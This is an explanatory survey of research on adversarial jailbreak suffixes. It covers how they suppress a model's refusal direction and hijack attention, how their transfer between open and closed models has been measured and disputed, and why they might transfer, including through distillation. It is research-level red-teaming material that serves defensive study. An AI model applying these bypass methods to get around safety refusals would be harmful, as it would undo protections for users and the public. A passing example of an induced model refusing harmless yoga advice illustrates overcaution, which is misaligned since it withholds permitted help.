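To find out what else a suffix does, researchers have to look at a model's activations. Each token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that the model's layers update in turn. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part processes each token separately, so a suffix can influence the reply only through attention.

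Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They looked at the template tokens that stand between the user's request and the model's reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result $r$ is also a list of numbers, and it points from typical activations for harmless requests towards typical activations for harmful ones. The researchers calculated it for each layer and each of these template tokens, then kept the version that controlled refusals best in a trial.

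They then removed the part of every activation that lay along this direction in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and now refused far fewer. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so it had not simply damaged the models.

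This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the direction and the refusals changed with it. The evidence doesn't settle what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could be something like "harm" or "danger". The direction also doesn't account for every refusal. After they removed it from Llama-2-7B-Chat, attacks succeeded on 79.9% of test requests without Meta's system prompt, but only 22.6% with it.

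The same work has more limited evidence about suffixes, covering only one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The researchers ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length, a control the 2023 transfer test lacked. They measured how closely the activation at the last token before the reply matched the refusal direction. The match was strong for the requests alone and with random text, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

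Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Each layer has several attention heads, which can each draw on different earlier tokens. These eight normally focused on the harmful request. When the suffix was added, they focused on it instead and contributed less to the refusal direction.

The comparison with random text shows that this suffix weakens the direction, and the interventions show that removing the direction can stop refusals, so the suffix probably works by weakening the direction. A more direct test would be to restore the direction while the suffix is present and check whether the refusals come back.

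### Attention at the start of the reply

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied many more suffixes. They computed 1,200, each for a single request, on Gemma2-2B, a small open Google model. They then combined the suffixes with 741 harmful requests to make almost 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

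The researchers sampled 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention between the suffix and different groups of later tokens. The attacks almost always failed when the template tokens just before the reply could not attend to the suffix. Blocking the reply's own tokens from attending to it had much less effect.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested whether the template tokens need the suffix only to produce the agreeable opening, without which the attack fails. They wrote the opening into the reply themselves and blocked the same connection again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffix must do something beyond getting the model to say "Sure".

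They also tried the reverse, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests and copying the output of attention at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. The model then complied in most cases, even though the text of the failed prompt had not changed. So blocking the connection usually stops an attack, and copying its output is often enough to make a failed attack succeed. This is stronger evidence about suffixes than the measurements on Qwen, because the researchers intervened on the proposed mechanism while a suffix was in the prompt.

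To measure how strongly a suffix dominates, they split the output of attention at the last template token, $Y$, into contributions $Y_i$ from each token $i$ up to that point. The score for a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in T} Y_i,\; Y \right\rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which counts only the part of a contribution that points the same way as the total. The scores of all tokens add up to 1. If the suffix had a score of 0.9, the rest of the prompt would account for 0.1 of the output.

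GCG suffixes scored about one and a half times as high as other added text, including human-written jailbreaks. In some layers, nearly all of the output came from the suffix rather than the harmful request. The researchers call this "hijacking", the same word Arditi and colleagues used for the shift they saw on Qwen.

Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, so the score accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the rankings. Unlike the blocking and copying experiments, this evidence is correlational, and some other property of a suffix could explain both its score and its success. The pattern also appeared among only the attacks that the model had refused, which rules out the possibility that a high score is just a by-product of success.

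Most of this work concerns a single model with 2 billion parameters, although the researchers repeated important tests on other small models. They measured how much a suffix contributes, but left for later how that contribution affects directions such as the one for refusal.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the effect of refusal training is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. That would make refusals easier for a suffix to bypass than if the training affected the whole reply equally.

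They began with base models, which have no refusal training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When they started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. People who begin a sentence with these words rarely go on to help, and the base models had presumably learned this pattern from ordinary text. Refusal training could therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings very likely. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

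To check whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model along the text of a harmful reply $y$ to a request $x$. At each position $k$ they calculated the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

which is zero if the two models give the same probabilities for the next token. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. When the researchers began the reply with some of the harmful text, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50% as they supplied more tokens.

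The usual training methods make this outcome likely. The example answers that people write for training don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, training has little chance to correct what follows a harmful opening.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what this means for a suffix. Let $o$ be an agreeable opening and $h$ a harmful continuation:

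$$P(o, h \mid x) = P(o \mid x)\; P(h \mid x, o)$$

Suppose a base model opens agreeably half the time and, when it does, continues harmfully 80% of the time, so it does both 40% of the time. If refusal training cuts the chance of an agreeable opening to 1 in 10,000 but doesn't change how the model continues after one, the combined chance falls to 1 in 12,500. A suffix that raises the chance of an agreeable opening back to one half also raises the combined chance back to 40%.

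The experiments with supplied openings are causal because the researchers changed the start of the reply and observed what followed, whereas the divergence only describes where two models differ. The connection to suffixes rests mainly on the fact that the search is designed to produce an agreeable opening. Qi and colleagues also report that training models to return to a refusal after a harmful start often made them more robust to suffix attacks, which supports the connection because the training changed the later part of the reply.

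### How the explanations fit together

All three studies suggest that the suffix acts at the boundary between the prompt and the reply. A plausible sequence is that the suffix dominates attention at the last template tokens, the harmful request contributes less there, the refusal direction stays weak, and the model begins agreeably and continues. The attention heads that Arditi and colleagues examined connect the first three steps. But this sequence combines results from different models, all small compared with commercial chatbots.

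The model still answers the request even though the suffix has displaced it. This is probably because the request loses influence at the template tokens, just before the reply begins, but stays in the prompt, so later tokens can still draw on it directly. The target opening also repeats the subject of the request.

The studies agree less about what happens after the reply's opening. Even when the researchers supplied an agreeable opening, blocking the suffix usually stopped the attack, and many suffixes made supplied openings more effective than random text did. These results don't fit the idea that refusal training affects only the first few tokens. Some resistance must remain after them, and the suffix helps to overcome it.

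Later work suggests that more than one direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on language model safety across languages, describes a finding by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that families of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, some concerned with safety and others with requests that are unclear or beyond a model's abilities. Yet pushing activations along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which may be why one direction seemed sufficient in 2024.

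Another revision separates recognising harm from refusing. Arditi and colleagues noted that in an earlier study by Andy Zou and other co-authors, suffixes had left a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged, which seemed to conflict with their own result. Both results can be right if harmfulness and refusal have different directions. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for the two, and showed that activations can still mark a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

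The signal can also persist far into a harmful reply, even when the model does not use it to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of replies. Activations at the inserted marker distinguished harmful from harmless replies, and did so more clearly as the replies got longer. Activations at the ordinary tokens of the reply were much less informative.

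Training can also make refusals less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard training method with a staged one, measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The models trained in stages also resisted better when the researchers wrote the start of the reply.

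## How reliably suffixes have transferred since 2023

Zou and colleagues measured transfer to closed models using suffixes from only three searches. Researchers who later repeated parts of the work confirmed that suffixes can transfer, but found that transfer is rare or absent between many pairs of models.

### What a replication has to hold fixed

An attack success rate depends on the source models, the target model, the test requests, the number of tries, and the judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success. If an attacker tries $k$ suffixes, $s_1$ to $s_k$, on every request $x$ in a test set $X$, the rate is

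$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\max_{1 \le i \le k}\; J\big(x,\, T(x \,\|\, s_i)\big)$$

Here $T$ gives the target's reply, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The maximum means one success in $k$ tries is enough. The source models determine which suffixes the attacker has, although they don't appear in the formula.

A change in any of these can change the rate even if the suffixes are no better or worse. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, point out that 25 of the requests in AdvBench, the 2023 benchmark, contain the word "bomb". They used a more varied selection of 50 of its requests instead.

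Transfer is hard to measure on closed models, which their owners can change. Meade and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but drew few conclusions, because OpenAI might have patched the models against such suffixes and outsiders can't see the system prompts and filters around them. A low success rate on a closed model could mean that suffixes transfer badly or that its owner has learned to block them.

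Some models also comply without a suffix, as GPT-4 sometimes did in 2023. Koala-7B, an open chatbot, gave harmful replies to 32% of plain AdvBench requests. Meade and colleagues therefore report the rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, counting negative differences as zero.

### Disagreements over what counts as success

Judging thousands of replies by hand takes a long time, so researchers usually use a program. The simplest kind searches for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts every reply without one as a success. According to Meade and colleagues, the 2023 study by Zou and colleagues used this method, although Zou and colleagues defined success as a reasonable attempt to comply and mentioned human judgement. The list of nearly thirty phrases includes "illegal" and "As an", so a reply that describes a crime in full counts as a refusal if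 one of its sentences begins "As an example".

Other judges are language models that assess the reply's content. Suppose a user asks six times how to forge a concert ticket and gets these replies.

| Reply | Refusal-phrase judge | Content judge |
|---|---|---|
| Declines with "I'm sorry" | Failure | Failure |
| Opens with "Sure", then tells a joke about concerts | Success | Failure |
| Opens with "Sure", repeats the request and stops | Success | Failure |
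| Describes how organisers detect forgeries | Success | Failure |
| Warns that forgery is illegal, then explains how to do it | Failure | Success |
| Explains how to do it without comment | Success | Success |

The success rate is 67% under the first judge and 33% under the second, and their verdicts match only on the first and last replies. On real replies, errors of this kind probably tend to inflate the success rates of suffix attacks, because the search aims for an agreeable opening whether or not a useful answer follows. In one example from Meade and colleagues, the model Starling-7B-β was asked how to steal from a shop. It began with "Sure" and then advised shoppers to make a list before going out.

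Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested how much the measured success rate depends on the judge. They ran GCG directly on two small open models and scored the results with both kinds of judge, using GPT-4o to assess the content. The prompts were from AdvBench and a set of requests for harmful computer code. The table gives success rates in per cent.

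| Model | Requests | Refusal phrases | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Code | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Code | 80.6 | 63.4 |

On AdvBench, the same attack's success rate falls by a third for the first model and by about 40% for the second. The drop is smaller for code, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the rates.

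*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standardised test of attacks and defences, also found that a phrase-based success rate can change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model generates before the researchers cut it off. Presumably a longer reply has more chances to include a phrase from the list, such as a closing reminder that something is illegal. Earlier studies had used different lengths, so Mazeika and colleagues consider comparisons between them "effectively meaningless", and they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Meade and colleagues stopped at 64, which would miss a model that spends a paragraph on warnings before it complies.

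Content judges also make mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues tested several on replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, on random harmless paragraphs, and on replies that carry out a different harmful request from the one in the test. Many judges from earlier studies did badly. Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, which labels content as harmful or harmless, and acknowledge that they did not check whether harmful replies were relevant or helpful.

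HarmBench, like the 2023 study, counts a model's clear attempt to comply as a successful attack even if the answer is wrong, to assess the model's refusals separately from its abilities. Companies have begun to work on the separate question of how dangerous a jailbreak is. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards.

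### Repeating the 2023 searches

Meade and colleagues first checked that their version of GCG worked as the original had in 2023. They computed three suffixes on Vicuna-7B and three on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the original settings and the refusal-phrase judge, then tested each suffix on the model it came from. The table shows success rates in per cent on 100 requests they had not used in the search.

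| Model | 2023 result, one suffix | Repeat, best of three | Repeat, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98.0 | 93.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84.0 | 59.7 | 38.0 |

Results varied widely among the three suffixes for each model, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The 2023 figures, each from a single suffix, therefore seem to come from good runs, especially the one for Llama 2. Meade and colleagues did not repeat the original study exactly, since they drew their own requests at random and used Vicuna 1.5, which may not be the version used originally.

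They also repeated part of the 2023 transfer test. They computed three suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco together, as Zou and colleagues had done for their third suffix, and tried them on four open models with the 388 requests from that test. The success rates were similar to those of 2023, though higher on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat.

Meade and colleagues then tested suffixes on a wider range of targets, thirteen open models, and used Llama-Guard to judge the responses. They computed the suffixes on three combinations of source models from the 2023 study: Vicuna-7B, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco. For each combination they computed three suffixes, allowing up to 24 hours per search. They tested with the same 25 requests they had used in the search, which should have made success easier because only the model was new.

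Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those computed only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco-7B. On average, the suffixes did not increase harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or Starling-7B-β.

Among the closed models, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 results they cite come from the refusal-phrase judge, so those results are better evidence that transfer happens than of its exact rate. The GPT-4 result is harder to interpret because OpenAI had had months to respond by then.

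The word "universal" in their paper's title can mislead, because it refers to many models, not many requests. For some models, the new results support the 2023 claim that a single suffix works on many requests. Suffixes computed on four chatbots with weak safety training worked even better on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used to find them. They also worked on other kinds of request, such as those for hate speech. The version published in 2025, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, omits "universal" from its title and describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable".

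### Preference training and imitation

The open models that resisted best, Llama 2-Chat, Gemma and Starling, had all been trained by preference optimisation, meaning reinforcement learning from human feedback or other methods that learn from comparisons between replies. Models such as Vicuna and Koala had only been fine-tuned to imitate example answers.

To study the difference, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned three models from the Llama 2 base model. They trained one on conversations in which Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the answers. They trained another, Saferpaca-7B, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples, and the third, SelfAlign-7B, on answers that a base model wrote with the help of a few guidelines.

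The model that imitated Llama 2-Chat learned its refusals but not its resistance to suffixes. Without a suffix, it gave harmful replies only 0.2% of the time on average across five sets of harmful requests, compared with 0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1% for Starling-7B-β. But GCG broke all three fine-tuned models within the first few steps of the search, whereas it was slow and unreliable against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β.

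This comparison is informative because the imitator and Llama-2-7B-Chat have the same base model. But it doesn't show that preference optimisation itself makes the difference, because Meta's training also differed in amount and data and included a separate safety stage. Meade and colleagues also tried suffixes from 21 models or combinations of models. Even the best had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, but some transferred well to Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B.

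The rule that preference training for safety protects models from transferred suffixes has exceptions. OpenChat-3.5-7B had no such training, yet suffixes failed to transfer to it in some tests. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with human preferences, yet it is the closed model on which the suffixes worked best. Llama 2-Chat was better protected than GPT-3.5 against suffixes computed on Vicuna, which was trained on GPT-3.5's outputs.

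Preference training also made it harder to find suffixes, so the failed transfers are harder to interpret. Three suffixes computed on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points. Two had no effect, so the third must have worked on just three of the 25 requests. When suffixes this weak also fail on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the failure may have little to do with transfer. Suffixes computed on Vicuna did work on Vicuna, so their failures on other models are better evidence about transfer.

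Meade and colleagues conclude that GCG rarely finds a suffix that transfers to a preference-trained model, even with more computing time than they think an average attacker would have. They don't claim that no suffix can transfer to such a model.

### Model families and model size

HarmBench compares 18 attack methods across 33 models, using a set of 510 harmful tasks. The methods include three versions of GCG: one that searches for a suffix for a single request, one that searches for a suffix for many requests, and one that transfers the result to other models. No method worked well on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one method. The success of transferred suffixes also depended on the model, so even a standardised test gives no single success rate for them.

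Llama-2-13B-Chat resisted the three versions of GCG better on average than any other model except one that Mazeika and colleagues had trained specifically against the attack. GCG by itself succeeded 31.8% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30.2% on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Zou and colleagues had reported 56% for separate searches on the 7B model, but the tests used different requests and judges, so both figures could be correct.

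The similar results for the two sizes of Llama 2 are consistent with a broader comparison by Mazeika and colleagues, who tested four attack methods on six model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Success rates were stable within each family but varied widely between families, so they concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

Two models can be equally hard to attack but have different weaknesses, so a model's average resistance doesn't show which other models' suffixes will work on it. This is consistent with the finding that suffixes don't transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2-Chat.

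Tan and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that larger size makes models less vulnerable to GCG. With GPT-4o as judge, GCG's success rate on AdvBench was highest on the Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters, lower on the Llama model, which has a billion, and only 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion. But the three models come from three developers who trained them differently, so HarmBench, which compares sizes within a model family, is better evidence about the effect of size.

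### Pictures that did not transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested whether images computed to jailbreak one model also work on others, as suffixes sometimes do. Carlini and colleagues had used similar images against chatbots that accept pictures. Schaeffer's team used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves.

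Each attack adjusted a picture until the model it was computed on, the source model, was likely to give harmful answers to many different requests. This worked on every source model, but the pictures had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared the source model's image-processing component or language model. A picture computed on eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps as a picture for one model, but it failed on every model outside the group. Pictures that break several models therefore exist, but adding more source models did not make the search find more general ones.

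The researchers then looked for targets close enough to the source for transfer to work. They built most of the models in this test from identical parts and changed one training detail at a time. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the replies were.

| Target | Approximate score without the attack (%) | Approximate score with the picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | Not given | 87.5 |
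| Same starting point, additional training data | 15 | 40 to 60 |
| Same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | 30 | 40 |
| Same starting point, training in two stages instead of one | Not given | No transfer |

Training the model for two more passes through the same data removed most of the adversarial image's effect. When the researchers computed the image on eight models closely related to the target, transfer improved to nearly the highest possible scores, but it still failed on the model trained in two stages. An attacker targeting a closed model would rarely have eight closely related models to use.

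Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise that they do not claim such attacks are impossible. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a method whose images do transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to searches that fit the source model too closely. Those failures were partly due to the search method, as they had been with text in June 2023.

These results show that a shared language model is not enough for an attack to transfer, and that an attack that works on one system can fail on a very similar one. They don't apply directly to suffixes, because suffixes must be made of real tokens and images don't have to be.

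### Newer models and a claim from 2026

A more recent test used GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The refusal-phrase judge was useless because the reasoning rarely contained the usual phrases. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 12.3% of requests for harmful code, a higher rate than on AdvBench, while the plain requests almost never succeeded.

These low rates are partly due to a small search. To keep the computation manageable, Tan and colleagues tried 100 swaps per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 strings in all, less than a tenth of the number in the 2023 experiments. A larger search might have done better, so 4.0% is not an upper limit on the success rate of suffixes against this model.

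The study also involved no transfer, because Tan and colleagues had the weights of all their targets. They describe transfer between models and model families as weak in current versions of GCG and leave testing it to future work.

CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast summary, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, is worded more confidently. It describes "jailbreaks found on small open weights models that transferred straight to frontier systems", meaning the most capable models. The guest, Matt Fredrikson, knows the subject first-hand because he was on the 2023 team. He also has a commercial interest in it, as he now also runs Gray Swan AI, a company that tests and secures AI systems.

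The summary leaves out which models were attacked, when, how often the jailbreaks succeeded, and whether they were suffixes. It moves from jailbreaks on open models to the more recent practice of training AI attackers by reinforcement learning, so the first part may refer to Fredrikson's own work in 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were frontier systems. If so, it adds no new evidence, and "straight" overstates how well the attack worked on Claude 2, where it succeeded on about 2% of requests.

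Other kinds of jailbreak also work on many systems. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests in poetic language. It lists GCG as one method among many. In the article, Fredrikson says that determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". This may well be true, but it is a claim about jailbreaks in general rather than suffixes.

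GPT-3.5 is still the best-supported case of computed suffixes transferring to a closed model. Two teams observed this transfer using suffixes from separate searches. In the later tests, suffixes from the same kinds of source models had no measurable effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A transfer rate therefore describes a particular source and target, and a high rate on GPT-3.5 is little help in predicting how the same suffix would affect a model released in 2026.

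## Why one string can break separately trained models

An explanation of why suffixes transfer between models also has to account for why they sometimes don't. The suffix that Zou and colleagues found using Vicuna and Guanaco worked on almost half the requests they tried with GPT-3.5 but on hardly any with Claude 2.

### Four explanations

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it may share some of ChatGPT's weaknesses. Zou and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the attack's high success rates on the GPT models. They noted that attacks on image classifiers often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones.

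A broader explanation is that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers rely partly on features that predict the right label but are easy to reverse with a small change to the image. If most cat photographs in a collection have a faint grain that the dog photographs lack, a classifier trained only to be accurate will use the grain, and so will another company's classifier trained on similar photographs. Adding the grain to a picture of a dog can then fool both. In a chatbot's training text, the equivalent might be markup that usually comes just before a direct answer.

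Tramèr and colleagues (2017) worked out conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between linear models. A simplified case gives the idea. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average inputs of two classes, and let a classifier with weights $w$ give input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$. Any classifier that scores the positive class higher on average satisfies

$$w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) > 0$$

If an attacker moves an input by $-\epsilon(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, the score changes by

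$$-\epsilon\, w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) < 0$$

The same change therefore lowers the score in every such classifier, even if the classifiers share only the data. How far the score falls depends on $w$, so the change may fool one classifier and not another.

Refusal training could also be the common cause. Developers use similar methods to teach models to refuse, and these methods may leave similar structures inside the models. A string that disables refusals in one model might then disable them in another.

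Finally, the string may contain an instruction, in rough English or in a form that only models can interpret. Any model that follows instructions might then act on it, regardless of who trained the model or how.

All four explanations can be partly true, but they differ in which models a suffix should break.

| Explanation | Prediction | 2023 results that fit | 2023 results that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
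| The source was distilled from the target | Transfer is strong to the copied model and weak to others | GPT-3.5 had the highest ensemble rate | Suffixes also worked on PaLM 2 and Claude 1 |
| Similar text taught the models the same fragile features | Transfer reaches many models, including models with no link to the source | Suffixes worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Claude 2 resisted almost completely, though it presumably learned from similar text |
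| Similar refusal training left similar structures | Transfer depends on how developers trained the refusals | Claude 1 and Claude 2 come from one company but differed greatly | Vicuna had no separate refusal training, yet its suffixes worked on models that did |
| The string contains an instruction that any model follows | Transfer reaches every capable model, and a plain version of the instruction works too | One suffix partly reads like a request to say "Sure" | The plain request for "Sure" never worked on Claude or PaLM 2 |

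None of the four explanations fits all the results. The simple version of the instruction explanation fits worst, because the suffixes did not work on all the models that followed instructions well. It fits better if the suffix is an instruction that people can't read. Odd strings computed to imitate ordinary prompts also work on several models, so different models seem to interpret some strange text in similar ways.

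The suffixes also worked on models that divide text into completely different tokens. This counts against the idea that a suffix exploits a defect in a few of the source model's tokens, because those tokens may never appear in another model's input.

Zou and colleagues have further evidence that a suffix has both a general and a model-specific part. As they optimized a suffix on four Vicuna and Guanaco models, they also tested it on closed models. In the first half of the run, the loss fell and the success rate on the closed models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the success rate began to fall. The search apparently first found something that affects many models, then began to fit peculiarities of the four it was run on.

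### How much distillation explains

If Vicuna copied ChatGPT's weaknesses, the suffixes computed on Vicuna alone should work best on GPT-3.5, the model it imitated. The better of the two worked on 34.3% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with GPT-4. Subtracting the share of requests that each model answered without a suffix leaves 32.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 26.5 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's six-point lead is fairly small, although GPT-4 comes from the same company and may have inherited some of the same weaknesses.

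Distillation doesn't explain the Guanaco result as easily, because Guanaco's training data excluded GPT outputs. If the suffix transferred because the open models had learned from ChatGPT's outputs, adding Guanaco to the search should have made it less effective on GPT-3.5, but the success rate rose to 47.4%. The rise comes from only one such search, so it could be luck.

PaLM 2 looks like the clearest evidence that distillation can't be the full explanation, since Vicuna did not learn from Google's model. The better Vicuna suffix still worked on 31.7% of requests with PaLM 2, and the same requests never worked without it. The suffix's success rate was only slightly higher with GPT-3.5, but the PaLM 2 figure counts eight replies per request, against one for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 may therefore have been much more vulnerable, as distillation would predict.

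As an "ultimate test", Zou and colleagues proposed making similar copies of Claude, GPT-4 and other models to see whether the attack then worked better. The December 2023 revision of their paper includes a partial test, which used suffixes computed on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. These suffixes had a higher average success rate across a group of closed models than suffixes from the other source models the researchers tried.

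An average over several targets can't test the distillation explanation's prediction about Claude, so this doesn't confirm the explanation. The invented example below shows two ways a source model trained on Claude's outputs could raise the average from 30% to 40%.

| Target | Ordinary source (%) | Claude-trained source, first case (%) | Claude-trained source, second case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 30 | 0 |
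| Model A | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Average | 30 | 40 | 40 |

In the first case, the whole gain comes from attacks on Claude, as distillation predicts. In the second, the suffixes work no better on Claude than before but break other models more often. That could happen if training on Claude's answers made the source model refuse more firmly, so that only stronger suffixes succeeded on it. Only separate success rates for each target, not the higher average, could show whether copying Claude helps an attacker break it.

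### Copying a model on purpose

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested distillation more directly, on open models. They took three pairs of models, each pair drawn from two different families, and trained one model (the student) to imitate the other (the teacher). In one pair, Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Google's Gemma-2 27B.

The researchers trained the students on the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and never sent the teachers a harmful request. This imitates a cautious attacker, who could collect harmless answers from a closed model without attracting attention. To preserve the students' ability to refuse, the researchers also trained each student on 5,120 refusals it had generated beforehand.

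They also measured whether the training made the models more alike inside. They fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded the activation at the last token. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations in that model. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbour pairs in the two models, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

A similarity of 1 means the models group the prompts in exactly the same way. For Qwen and Gemma, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. For a typical prompt, the two models agreed on about 44 of the 100 neighbours before the training and about 59 afterwards.

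After training, jailbreaks that worked well on a student transferred better to its teacher for all three pairs, as tested on a fixed collection of jailbreaks. The researchers also ran GCG on the students before and after training, and the suffixes from the trained students transferred better in every comparison.

This is the best evidence that distillation can cause transfer, because the researchers changed the student and observed the effect. It also counts against a narrow version of the refusal-training explanation. The students learned nothing directly about how their teachers refuse, but after distillation, attacks developed on the students still worked better against the teachers. Comparing these students with others trained on a third model's answers would show how much of the gain comes from copying this particular teacher rather than from extra training in general.

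### Similar insides and similar behaviour

In the same study, Angell and colleagues also looked for a link between similarity and transfer without any distillation. They tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts, which combined 33 strategies with 313 harmful requests, on each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They collected ten replies per prompt, and a judge scored how harmful and helpful each reply was. They used the average score to measure a jailbreak's strength on that model.

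For each pair of models, they measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model, the source, predicted its success on the other, the target. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairs of very similar models never scored badly, but some dissimilar pairs also scored well, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

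These results cover many kinds of jailbreak, most of them readable, and computed suffixes may depend more or less on similarity. The measure also reflects how jailbreaks rank, not how often they succeed. If only ten prompts break a target but they are the ten strongest on the source, the score is perfect even though transfer is rare.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that models can share weaknesses even if they represent text differently inside. They consider a model that turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and multiplies it by weights $w$. A second model uses a transformed list, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and weights adjusted to match, $Q^T w$. The transformation cancels out:

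$$(Q^T w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The two models give the same output for every input, so any string that breaks one also breaks the other, but changing the same internal number in both may break only one. Suppose the first model multiplies its internal numbers (3, 1) by weights (0, 2) and adds the results to get a score of 2. The second model stores the same information in reverse order, as (1, 3) with weights (2, 0), and also gets 2. If an attacker subtracts 1 from the second internal number in each model, the first model's score falls to 0 and the second model's score stays at 2.

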